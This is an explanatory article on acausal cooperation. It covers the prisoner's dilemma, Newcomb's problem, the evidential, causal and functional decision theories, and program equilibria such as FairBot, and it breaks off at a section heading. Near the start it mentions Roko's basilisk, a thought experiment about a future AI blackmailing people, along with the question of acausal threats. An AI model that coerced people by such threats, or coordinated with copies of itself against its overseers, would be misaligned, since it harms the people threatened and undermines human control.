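# Acausal cooperation and threats: why agents that cooperate without contact can also threaten, and whether they can be blackmailed

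## The claim and the decision theory behind it

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate with or affect each other. Each predicts what the other will do and acts on the prediction. According to the acausal trade article in the wiki of LessWrong, a web forum where much of this theory developed, the idea grew out of a debate about the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players who each reason soundly by the usual standard both end up worse off than they could have been. Some theories of rational choice lead such players to cooperate. But an agent that responds to its predictions of others might respond to a predicted threat as readily as to a predicted favour, which would make its ability to cooperate look like a weakness.

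The editors of the LessWrong wiki deny that this follows. Their claim, which they make in an article on Roko's basilisk (a thought experiment of 2010 about blackmail by a future AI), has three parts:

1. A number of decision algorithms can follow through on acausal threats and promises, by the same methods that let them cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas.
2. This does not imply that anyone can blackmail an agent that runs such an algorithm.
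3. To follow through on blackmail against such an agent would also take a large amount of shared information and trust between the two parties.

Two choices can depend on each other without either causing the other, for example when both come from the same reasoning. Such a dependence is *acausal*. A *promise* is a commitment to do something the other party wants if that party does its share. A *threat* is a commitment to do something the other party wants to avoid, unless that party complies. To *follow through* is to carry out a promise or threat when doing so no longer brings any benefit.

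The first part of the claim is about making threats and the second is about receiving them, so the editors are rejecting the inference that an agent able to make threats must also be open to blackmail. They write that nobody has formally shown that such agents give in to blackmail or which situations would expose them to it, and that nobody has worked out a full theory. They do not offer a proof that these agents are safe.

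### The prisoner's dilemma and the argument for defecting

Two players each choose, once and without contact, whether to cooperate or to defect. The LessWrong editors use these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $10 each | $0 for you, $15 for the other |
| **You defect** | $15 for you, $0 for the other | $1 each |

The dollars stand for whatever a player values. Altruists who care about different causes can also face a prisoner's dilemma, so making the players kinder does not solve the problem.

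If the other player cooperates, you get $15 by defecting and $10 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. You do better by defecting in both cases, so you should defect. This is the dominance argument (one option *dominates* another when it does better whatever the rest of the world is like). But if the other player reasons the same way, you each get $1 when you could each have had $10.

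Dominance arguments sometimes fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she shouldn't study because the effort is wasted whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it. She is wrong because studying changes her chance of passing. A dominance argument works only if the thing held fixed (the exam result, the other player's move) is independent of the choice. Decision theorists disagree about what kind of independence is required, but the disagreement doesn't affect most ordinary decisions.

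*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers two identical deterministic agents, each of whom knows that the other is identical. They will make the same move, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. But neither move causes the other, so each agent can still follow the dominance argument without making a mistake about causes.

### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

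The same clash appears in a puzzle with only one player. The physicist William Newcomb invented it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that you would take that box alone.

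Nozick restated the two opposing arguments in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Martin Gardner's 1974 column in *Scientific American*. The argument for taking one box is that the predictor has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will almost certainly get $1 million if you take one box and $1,000 if you take both. The argument for taking both is that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in with attempts to resolve the puzzle, 89 favored taking one box, 37 favored taking both, and 22 proposed cheating or objected to the set-up.

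Each argument belongs to a general theory. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) holds that you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had chosen. To value an act, you weight each outcome by its probability *given that you perform the act*:

value of A = sum over states S of P(S given A) × utility of A in S

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) holds that you should choose the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. You list the ways the world might be that your act cannot influence, and you weight the outcomes by the plain probabilities of those states:

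value of A = sum over states K of P(K) × utility of A in K

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through Newcomb's problem with a predictor you trust to be right 95% of the time. Under EDT, one box is worth 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000 and two boxes are worth 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000, so an EDT agent takes one box. Under CDT, the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the choice. If q is your probability that the million is in the box, one box is worth £q million and two boxes are worth £1,000 more, so a CDT agent takes both whatever q is.

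Despite the gap between £950,000 and £51,000, CDT has defenders, and much of its appeal comes from cases where evidential reasoning looks absurd. Nozick describes a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also gives them a scholarly temperament; the other did not. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. But choosing academia would be evidence that he has the gene, so he goes into baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career cannot change who his father is, only what people should believe about it.

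EDT's defenders reply that a man who knows his own inclinations already has the evidence his choice would give him, so the choice adds no bad news. This reply is contested. Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the argument that enough self-knowledge resolves most cases of this kind, but they construct a case that they think it does not resolve.

### Why the dilemma with a twin is Newcomb's problem

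By the 1970s, it was common knowledge that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are related. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that they are the same problem and differ only in inessential details. He described a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner's situation comes down to three facts: he can take $1,000 (Lewis calls this "ratting") or leave it; he gets a million dollars if and only if his partner leaves the thousand; and nothing he does now affects whether he gets the million.

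Newcomb's problem shares the first two facts but differs in the third, because the player gets the million if and only if someone predicts that he will leave the thousand. Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction could come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. In fact, nobody needs to predict anything, as long as the million depends on some process that *could* serve as a basis for predicting the choice. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the player in a replica of his predicament and watching what it does. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the fellow prisoner. So the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

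A poor replica is enough. Lewis calculates that, if value goes by money, EDT and CDT part ways as soon as the player thinks the process more than 50.05% reliable. That figure depends on the huge gap between a thousand and a million. With the smaller payoffs of $10, $1, $15 and $0 the bar is higher, and the sums are short enough to do in full. Let p be your probability that the other player will choose as you do, whichever way you choose. Under EDT,

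- cooperating is worth 10p,
- defecting is worth 1p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 14p,

and cooperating wins when p is above 15/24, or 62.5%. With a partner who is 80% likely to match you, that is $8 against $3.80. With a perfect twin it is $10 against $1. Under CDT you use instead your probability q that the other player cooperates, and you keep it the same for both of your options:

- cooperating is worth 10q,
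- defecting is worth 15q + 1(1 − q) = 14q + 1.

Defecting earns 4q + 1 dollars more than cooperating, so it is better for every q. A CDT agent therefore defects against both a stranger and an exact copy.

Below 62.5%, defection is rational under both theories. Lewis says in a note that defecting is rational on any conception of rationality when the partners are too unlike or are both likely to choose at random. The theories disagree only about players who have real information about each other's reasoning.

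### The causal theorist's reason for defecting

Most decision theorists who accept CDT know that the twins are alike and still stand by its answer. The LessWrong editors say that CDT "tacitly assumes" that the two choices are independent, which is a little unfair to its defenders if it suggests that they have missed the correlation. Lewis wrote that it is rational to rat however alike the partners are, and however certain they are that they will decide alike, because a prisoner who rats is better off than if he had not, and his partner's choice would have been the same either way. *Causal decision theory* (Joyce, 2016) gives the standard argument for a prisoner whose partner is simply "Twin", which is that what you do won't affect what Twin does, and whichever Twin is doing, you spend less time in jail if you rat. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cooperating with a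 twin is auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is a sign of a good result but does nothing to produce one.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an argument about advice. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to have as much money as possible. She will tell you to take both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full. Since you already know what she would say, the argument goes, you should take both without waiting to hear it. The argument also applies to the twin case, because a friend who had watched your twin choose would tell you to defect whichever move she had seen.

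One obvious objection to defecting is that two CDT twins leave with $1 each, while two EDT twins leave with $10 each. Lewis answered the same objection for Newcomb's problem in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that people who take both boxes never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't in the box when they chose; the riches were "reserved for the irrational". A defecting twin can similarly say that her partner was defecting, so cooperating would have left her with nothing.

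Lewis did not think this reply should convert anyone. Both sides could accept it only if they agreed that a predictor can knowingly reward people for being irrational, *whatever* rationality turns out to be, and a believer in EDT cannot agree to that. Once the predictor credibly announces a large reward for some choice, that choice becomes the best news available and is therefore rational by EDT's standard. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the two sides were at a standoff.

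The dispute is over the meaning of "what would have happened". The causal theorist imagines changing her own move while her twin's stays the same. Soares and Fallenstein object that this is impossible for identical deterministic agents, because their moves are logically connected and one cannot cooperate while the other defects. Leslie (1991) made a related point by imagining a universe with two matching halves, each containing a copy of the same person. If I want a bird dead in the other half, I need only throw a stone in mine, since my double must throw his too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as causing for getting things done. He also thought Lewis had not accepted the force of his own points about replicas. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) builds a third theory on the idea that an agent chooses what its reasoning outputs, wherever that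 reasoning runs.

Decision theorists mostly side with CDT on Newcomb's problem. In the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one. Philosophers as a whole were much more divided. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 39% of 1,071 respondents favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. The question was about Newcomb's problem, not the twin dilemma, though anyone persuaded by Lewis's argument should answer both the same way.

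A causal theorist can consistently grant that if you expect to meet Newcomb's predictor tomorrow, it is worth becoming today the sort of person who takes one box, because the disposition will cause the predictor to fill that box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a way to reconcile the two camps, since cultivating the disposition is rational even though the act it leads to is not. Soares and Fallenstein draw the opposite conclusion from nearly the same observation. They argue that someone writing the decision algorithm for an agent that will play against its own copy should not write CDT, and that an agent already in that game does better to cooperate.

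## How an agent cooperates with a copy or a predictor

An agent who follows functional decision theory does not ask which of her acts would have the best effects. She asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best effects, wherever that procedure is running. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the procedure as a fixed mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. In a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, she reasons as follows:

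1. My twin and I compute the same function, so we will both do whatever it returns.
2. Suppose it returns "cooperate". Then I cooperate, my twin cooperates, and I get $10.
3. Suppose it returns "defect". Then we both defect, and I get $1.
4. I prefer $10, so it returns "cooperate".

She never expects the $15, because no single output of the function leads to it. An EDT agent also cooperates, but she does so because her cooperating is evidence that her twin cooperates too.

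Newcomb's predictor may think differently from the agent, but an accurate predictor has some model of her and forecasts her choice by working out what her function returns. So when she supposes a different output, she supposes a different forecast as well as a different act. She then calculates the same expected values as an EDT agent and takes one box. She thinks it makes no sense to imagine her act changing while her function, and an accurate forecast of it, stay the same, but she does not think that her choice sends a signal into the past.

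### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind this reasoning *subjunctive dependence*. Two systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it. Their example is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If you see one display 7336, you can be fairly sure the other does too, even if their designs differ. You can't be certain, because a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit, but a small chance of error only weakens the dependence.

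Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the match doesn't depend on a common cause, such as the shared history of calculators on Earth. Calculators on different sides of the universe would agree too, even if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic separately. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) gives a sharper example. One calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both multiplying 123 by 456, and you know the exact physical state in which each one started. Normally, once you know all the causes of two events, learning how one turned out tells you nothing more about the other. But if you hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you conclude that the one on Venus does too. You knew how both calculators started, but you didn't know the answer to the multiplication, and both displays depend on it.

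Many correlations involve no dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. Ordinary causation is one kind of dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if the output had been different.

### The decision rule

The three theories fit into one notation. Let V be the payoff, x what the agent has observed, and E(V | ...) the payoff she expects under some assumption. Then

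- EDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | x, Act = a)
- CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | x, do(Act = a))
- FDT: choose the output a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it. The *do* operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a value, deletes the arrows that lead into it, and recomputes the variables downstream. Everything else stays the same.

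A CDT agent performs this operation on her physical act. Her act does not affect her twin's move, so that move stays fixed and she defects. If she uses FDT, she instead performs the operation on the output of her function. Arrows run from that output to her own act, to her twin's act and to any accurate forecast, so all of them change together. The formula can safely mention the function it defines because the agent needs only a variable for the output, which she can have before she knows its value.

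Topper (2020) points out in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that FDT and CDT recommend the same act when only the agent's own act depends on her decision function. An FDT agent therefore defects against a partner whose way of deciding is unrelated to hers.

### The smoking lesion

The standard test of whether a theory ignores mere correlations is a problem from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. It imagines a world where smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal lung cancer. The cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of everyone else. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000, and she can't tell whether she has the lesion.

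An EDT agent does not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking does her no harm. An FDT agent also smokes. Whether she develops cancer does not depend on a prediction of her function's output, so her chance of getting it is the same whichever output she supposes.

Topper works through a similar case with a gene in place of the lesion. The gene is present in 75% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. Cancer develops in 80% of people with the gene and 20% of people without it. Getting cancer is worth −100 units and smoking is worth 5. An EDT agent puts her chance of cancer at 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% if she smokes, so smoking has an expected value of −60. If she refrains, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, so refraining has an expected value of −26. CDT and FDT agents use the same chance of cancer for both options, so for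 them smoking is better by 5 units.

In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that nobody can consistently take one box and also smoke, since in both problems something outside the agent's control settles the outcome that matters most. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a CDT agent would gladly bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, but would see no point in binding herself not to smoke. The problems therefore differ even by CDT's standards. A causal theorist can accept this and add that the difference no longer matters once the prediction has been made.

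The smoking lesion is a poor argument against EDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. It requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires, which is odd in someone deciding whether to smoke. She also has to live among people who decide differently from her, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking and cancer wouldn't be correlated.

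They think other cases make the point better. In one, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose an EDT agent is nearly certain that she will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be evidence that a ray had struck her, so she takes the $1 and her belief comes true. CDT and FDT agents with the same belief take the $100 and prove it false. The example relies on the EDT agent's strange belief about herself. If she had expected to take the $100, she would have taken it.

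### Partners who are only similar

Most partners are not exact twins. If your partner's reasoning leads him to match your move with probability p, FDT gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, and cooperating is again better when p is above 62.5%. At p = 0.9, the expected payoff is $9 for cooperating and $2.40 for defecting. In Topper's dilemma, players get 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. These payoffs raise the threshold to 75%, so cooperating is still better with a partner who matches 80% of the time, with an expected payoff of 5.8 compared with 5.2 for defecting.

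EDT and FDT differ over which matches to include in p. Two brothers might tend to make the same move because they inherited the same temperament, even though they reason in completely different ways. An EDT agent may treat his own cooperation as evidence that his brother will cooperate. An FDT agent ignores this correlation, as he does in the smoking lesion problem, because his choice doesn't influence his brother's.

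It is therefore useful to separate the matches that come from shared reasoning from the matches that come from luck. Let s be the probability that your partner's move comes from the same function as yours, and suppose that otherwise he cooperates with probability q whatever you do. Then

- cooperating is worth 10s + (1 − s) × 10q,
- defecting is worth s + (1 − s) × (14q + 1).

If a partner who doesn't share your function is as likely to cooperate as to defect, cooperating is better when s is above 25%, so a modest chance of shared reasoning is enough. At 25%, your partner makes the same choice as you 62.5% of the time (the 25%, plus half of the other 75%), which is the earlier threshold. If unrelated partners always defect, s only has to exceed 10%. If they always cooperate, it has to exceed about 36%, because you gain more by defecting against someone who cooperates.

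Topper also simulated a population of 10,000 agents playing the dilemma in random pairs. Some always defected (as CDT agents do), some always cooperated, and some followed FDT. Each agent received a signal of its partner's type that was right 90% of the time, and the FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation, the expected payoff per game was 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and FDT agents came to dominate the population. When the signals were right 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents defected against everyone and did no better than the defectors.

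This result supports FDT less than it seems to. Topper assumes that two FDT agents who receive the same signal always act alike. A crude rule such as "cooperate with anyone who looks like me" would have done just as well in the simulation, without any theory of rational choice. Causal theorists can also accept the result, since they already distinguish between a beneficial disposition and a rational act.

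### From superrationality to timeless decision theory

The idea is older than FDT. Douglas Hofstadter called it *superrationality* in his 1983 *Scientific American* column. Superrational players assume that if a symmetrical problem has a right answer, they will all find the same one. So each can ignore the outcomes in which their choices differ and pick the better of the two left. This works only among players who can count on each other to reason this way, and it doesn't cover predictors.

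In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher argued that an act can be a means to an end without causing it. Yudkowsky and Soares name him among their forerunners and credit him with the variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* (TDT) turned the idea into a procedure. The agent chooses as though she controlled the result of the abstract computation she carries out, and with it the result of every copy and simulation of that computation. To do this, she adds a node for the computation's unknown result to a Pearl-style causal graph and varies that node. The graph shows who shares her reasoning and who is predicting it, so she no longer has to assume that everyone thinks alike. FDT uses the same construction.

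Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how to draw the graph in every case. The hard cases included computations whose correlation is uncertain, and computations that reason abstractly about other computations without simulating them.

A commenter on the post described a case in which TDT seems to defeat itself. Each TDT agent knows it is as likely to face a CDT agent as another TDT agent. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing. A TDT agent expects 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates, and a CDT agent facing it gets 6. A TDT agent in the CDT agent's place would have got 5. So even if you followed TDT yourself, you would choose to send a CDT agent into this game. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the theory for problems where others respond only to what you decide, whereas here they respond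 to how your decision depends on theirs. He still found the dilemma interesting and counted problems of this kind among those he had left open.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues against CDT with a version of the twin dilemma in which the twin is a perfect copy. You are a deterministic piece of software that wants money only for itself. Your copy is far away, but you both receive exactly the same inputs, and each of you is in a room with a whiteboard. Each of you can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself. Your copy will write whatever you write on your whiteboard, and you couldn't make the two boards differ even if someone offered you ten million dollars to do it. Carlsmith concludes that you can in effect control what your distant copy does, and that CDT is wrong to recommend taking the thousand. He finds defection harder to accept here than two-boxing in Newcomb's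 problem.

A causal theorist will answer that this is only correlation, and that calling it control begs the question. A more awkward problem is that Carlsmith's argument treats impossible outcomes inconsistently. It rules out those in which the copies differ, because deterministic copies with the same inputs can't differ. But if the software is in fact going to defect, mutual cooperation is just as impossible, and you still have to reason about it to compare the two matching outcomes.

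### Supposing that a function had a different output

The main technical objection to functional decision theory (FDT) is that it requires an agent to reason about logical impossibilities. If the agent's function returns "cooperate" on some input, it does so of logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. But the decision rule requires the agent to work out what would happen if the function returned "defect" on that input. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" clause could not have been true a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason with counterpossibles, and they consider this the main drawback of FDT relative to causal decision theory (CDT).

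Schwarz (2018), who had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, develops this objection in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows, and *everything* follows from a mathematical falsehood. An agent who reasons this way will conclude that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

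Even if the agent finds a way to block these inferences, Schwarz argues, her probabilities will still be incoherent. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that her function does not return what she is supposing. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility from more basic constraints on preference, applies to FDT as well as to CDT. Schwarz's argument would undercut this claim, because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

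It is also unclear what she should hold fixed when she imagines FDT returning a different answer in this problem. If she can't hold fixed its answers to other problems, Schwarz says, she may end up choosing an act here because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem", which could easily be true. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar theory, in which the agent asks "What if I used a different decision function?" They reject it because the predictor models the function the agent actually has. For the prediction to match her act, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the original problem.

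Their reply seems too hasty for some predictors. If a predictor examined you yesterday, and you had been a different kind of agent then, that would have *caused* a different forecast, so you don't need to suppose anything impossible. The reply works better for a twin who came to reason like you independently. If you suppose that you are a different kind of agent, you can't conclude anything about him unless you already have a reason to suppose that he is different too.

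### How defenders reply, and how far the work has got

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians easily reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This example helps more with an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do than with the agent they describe in Newcomb's problem, who is almost certain that she takes one box and still has to imagine taking two.

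Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that the agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as "How would this predictor's forecast change if my function returned something else?", and doesn't need a general theory of counterpossibles. People seem able to answer such questions. The formula avoids the general problem by taking the graph G as given, just as CDT takes a causal graph as given. But Pearl showed how to work out causal graphs from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. They describe finding a way to do so as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

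Soares goes further in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that any deterministic agent has to reason about impossibilities, because it considers several options but will take only one. In his view, the theories differ only in which impossibilities the agent imagines, and a CDT agent imagines the wrong ones because it pictures a perfect predictor making a mistake.

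Schwarz doesn't accept that CDT agents are in the same position. He says that when a causal theorist asks what would happen if you took one box, they are considering a scenario in which your decision function returns "one box", which is possible. This seems right. The laws of physics and the state of your brain may rule out your taking one box, but you could have had a different brain, whereas arithmetic could not have been different. Soares can fairly say that CDT also departs from the facts, but FDT departs from them in a way that is harder to make sense of.

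Soares says that researchers know how to respect logical dependencies in many simple cases, though not in general. There has also been progress on neighbouring problems. Work on *reflective oracles* (idealised devices that answer questions about programs which can themselves consult the device) shows how agents can form stable beliefs about each other without getting caught in a loop of "she thinks that I think". But that work used CDT agents, partly because there was no general algorithm for computing what would follow from a different logical output. In 2020 Topper still called detecting logical dependencies from raw data the biggest open problem in FDT. No solution has yet won general acceptance, and in worked examples the graph is still drawn by hand.

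### When two agents count as running the same procedure

Even a full theory of counterpossibles might not be enough to determine which agents depend on the same function. Perfect copies with identical inputs clearly do. But the function in the FDT formula takes the agent's beliefs and observations as inputs, and two people never share all of those, so on a strict reading they never compute the same function on the same input.

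A looser reading that requires only the same answer is too weak. A program that always cooperates gives the same answer as an FDT agent who is facing her twin. If that were enough, she would have to suppose that the program would defect if she did, and so she would cooperate with it. Topper's FDT agents instead defect when the signal shows that a partner always cooperates, because the partner's move doesn't depend on their reasoning. But requiring the same inner workings would be too strict, since the two calculators can differ in design. The right standard must lie in between, and neither Topper nor Yudkowsky and Soares say where.

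Soares's correspondent in the MIRI exchange suggested treating similar agents as random processes that share some of their parameters, while each also reacts to private information. Soares thought this was general enough, provided that any program could generate the probabilities. This model can describe a known partial similarity, but it doesn't help you recognise one in an unfamiliar agent.

An agent may also find it hard to make herself less similar to her partners. Yudkowsky considers someone who acts on random noise to break the correlation with her group, so that she can defect while the others cooperate. But the others may reason the same way, in which case they will try it too.

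The question matters most in everyday cases, where nobody is a perfect copy of anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to someone who hates exercise but wants to get fit. If she skips the gym today, she should expect to skip it next week for the same reasons, so she goes. They add that this requires there to be no relevant differences between the two decisions, but they don't say which differences are relevant, so the agent has to judge that herself. With the payoffs of $10, $1, $15 and $0, someone who puts p at 0.9 should cooperate, while someone who puts it at 0.5 for the same partner should defect.

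## How programs cooperate by reading each other

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program to move on her behalf. Each program receives the other's source code as input before either moves, so neither has to guess how similar the other's decision procedure is to its own. The programs exchange no messages and neither sees the other's move, but each can try to work out from the code what the other will do. Because programs are mathematical objects, one can prove which pairs of them cooperate.

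### Cooperating with an exact copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the standard example, a program that compares the two players' source code as text, cooperates if the texts are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they get $10 each. A player who submits anything else gets at most $1, because the texts no longer match and the other program defects. The pair is therefore a *program equilibrium*, meaning neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

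A causal decision theorist can accept this, since her choice of program causes the other program to cooperate. But as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, the program itself moves only after its opponent has predicted the move from its code. The program is therefore like a player facing Newcomb's boxes.

Tennenholtz's equilibrium is fragile. If you add a comment to one of the two copies, they defect against each other, and so do a version in C++ and a version in Python. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A player could give her program a list of other texts to cooperate with, but she would have to work out in advance which programs to include. Players who can't communicate also have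 no obvious way to settle on the same text.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues describe a program, FairBot, that searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These are enough because logicians can encode statements about programs and proofs as statements about numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

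Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This is harder to see, because each one cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it looks as if neither can go first. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, or seen others ask them, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself.

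By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic can prove the statement "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. This is surprising because you might expect a reliable system to prove such a statement for any S. For example, if Peano arithmetic could prove that the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture, is true if it is provable, then it could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

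The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true" but does not prove S. Then you can add "S is false" as an axiom without creating a contradiction. The enlarged system proves that S is false, and therefore that S has no proof in the original system. But this amounts to the enlarged system proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

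Now take two FairBots, Left and Right, which may have different source codes. Let A be the statement "Left cooperates with Right" and B the statement "Right cooperates with Left". The proof by Barasz and colleagues goes as follows:

1. If A is provable, Right will find a proof of it and cooperate, so B is true. If B is provable, Left will find a proof of it and cooperate, so A is true. Arithmetic can prove both of these facts from the programs' code.
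2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. So arithmetic proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are both true".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B". Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The proof doesn't depend on the programs having identical text, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. It does depend on each program looking for a proof that the other cooperates. If a program instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, two copies of it defect against each other, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot. The same argument shows this, with cooperation and defection swapped.

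*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when this program meets a version of FairBot. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code turns each program into the other. The swap also reverses both moves, so the two programs must make opposite moves against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the defector. With the payoffs of $10, $1, $15 and $0, FairBot gets $15 and the other program, which sounded more generous, gets nothing.

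FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets $10 when it could have had $15. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, while FairBot and other PrudentBots pass it. For this second proof, PrudentBot needs the extra assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This is because FairBot defects against a defector when its search for a proof fails, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that any such search fails without proving its own consistency.

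### Proofs of limited length

FairBot may have to search forever, so no one could run it as described. Critch limited the search to proofs of at most k characters and had the program defect if it finds none. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two copies cooperate once k is large enough. The result also covers programs with different designs, as long as each one cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

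According to Levine (2026) in *Math for AI safety*, how large k has to be is still an open question. Duclaux and colleagues have checked the theory of these limited programs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. Some pairings remain unsettled because one program would have to prove that the other's search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within the same length limit. Duclaux and colleagues also say that the searches are finite but impractical to carry out, so they prove what the programs would do without running them. FairBot therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but it is not yet a program that a player could submit.

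### Cooperating by simulation

A simpler idea is to run the opponent's program and copy what it does. But two programs of this kind would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent acts against it and does the same.

Suppose the probability is 5%. When two copies play each other, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, until one of them cooperates outright, after 19 simulations on average. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5% of the time. The defector gets 0.05 × $15 + 0.95 × $1 = $1.70 on average, but would have gotten $10 by cooperating. Oesterheld compares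 his program to *tit for tat*, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

The program needs no theorem-proving, and Levine reports that supporters of simulation consider it more robust than cooperation by proof. However, a defector can exploit the program slightly, which cannot happen to FairBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a program that simulates and one that searches for proofs can cooperate with each other in equilibrium.

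Simulation works less well with more than two players. With three, each program simulates the other two 95% of the time, so every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average and the total grows without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls this a "hydra of simulations".

### The folk theorem and the unfair equilibria

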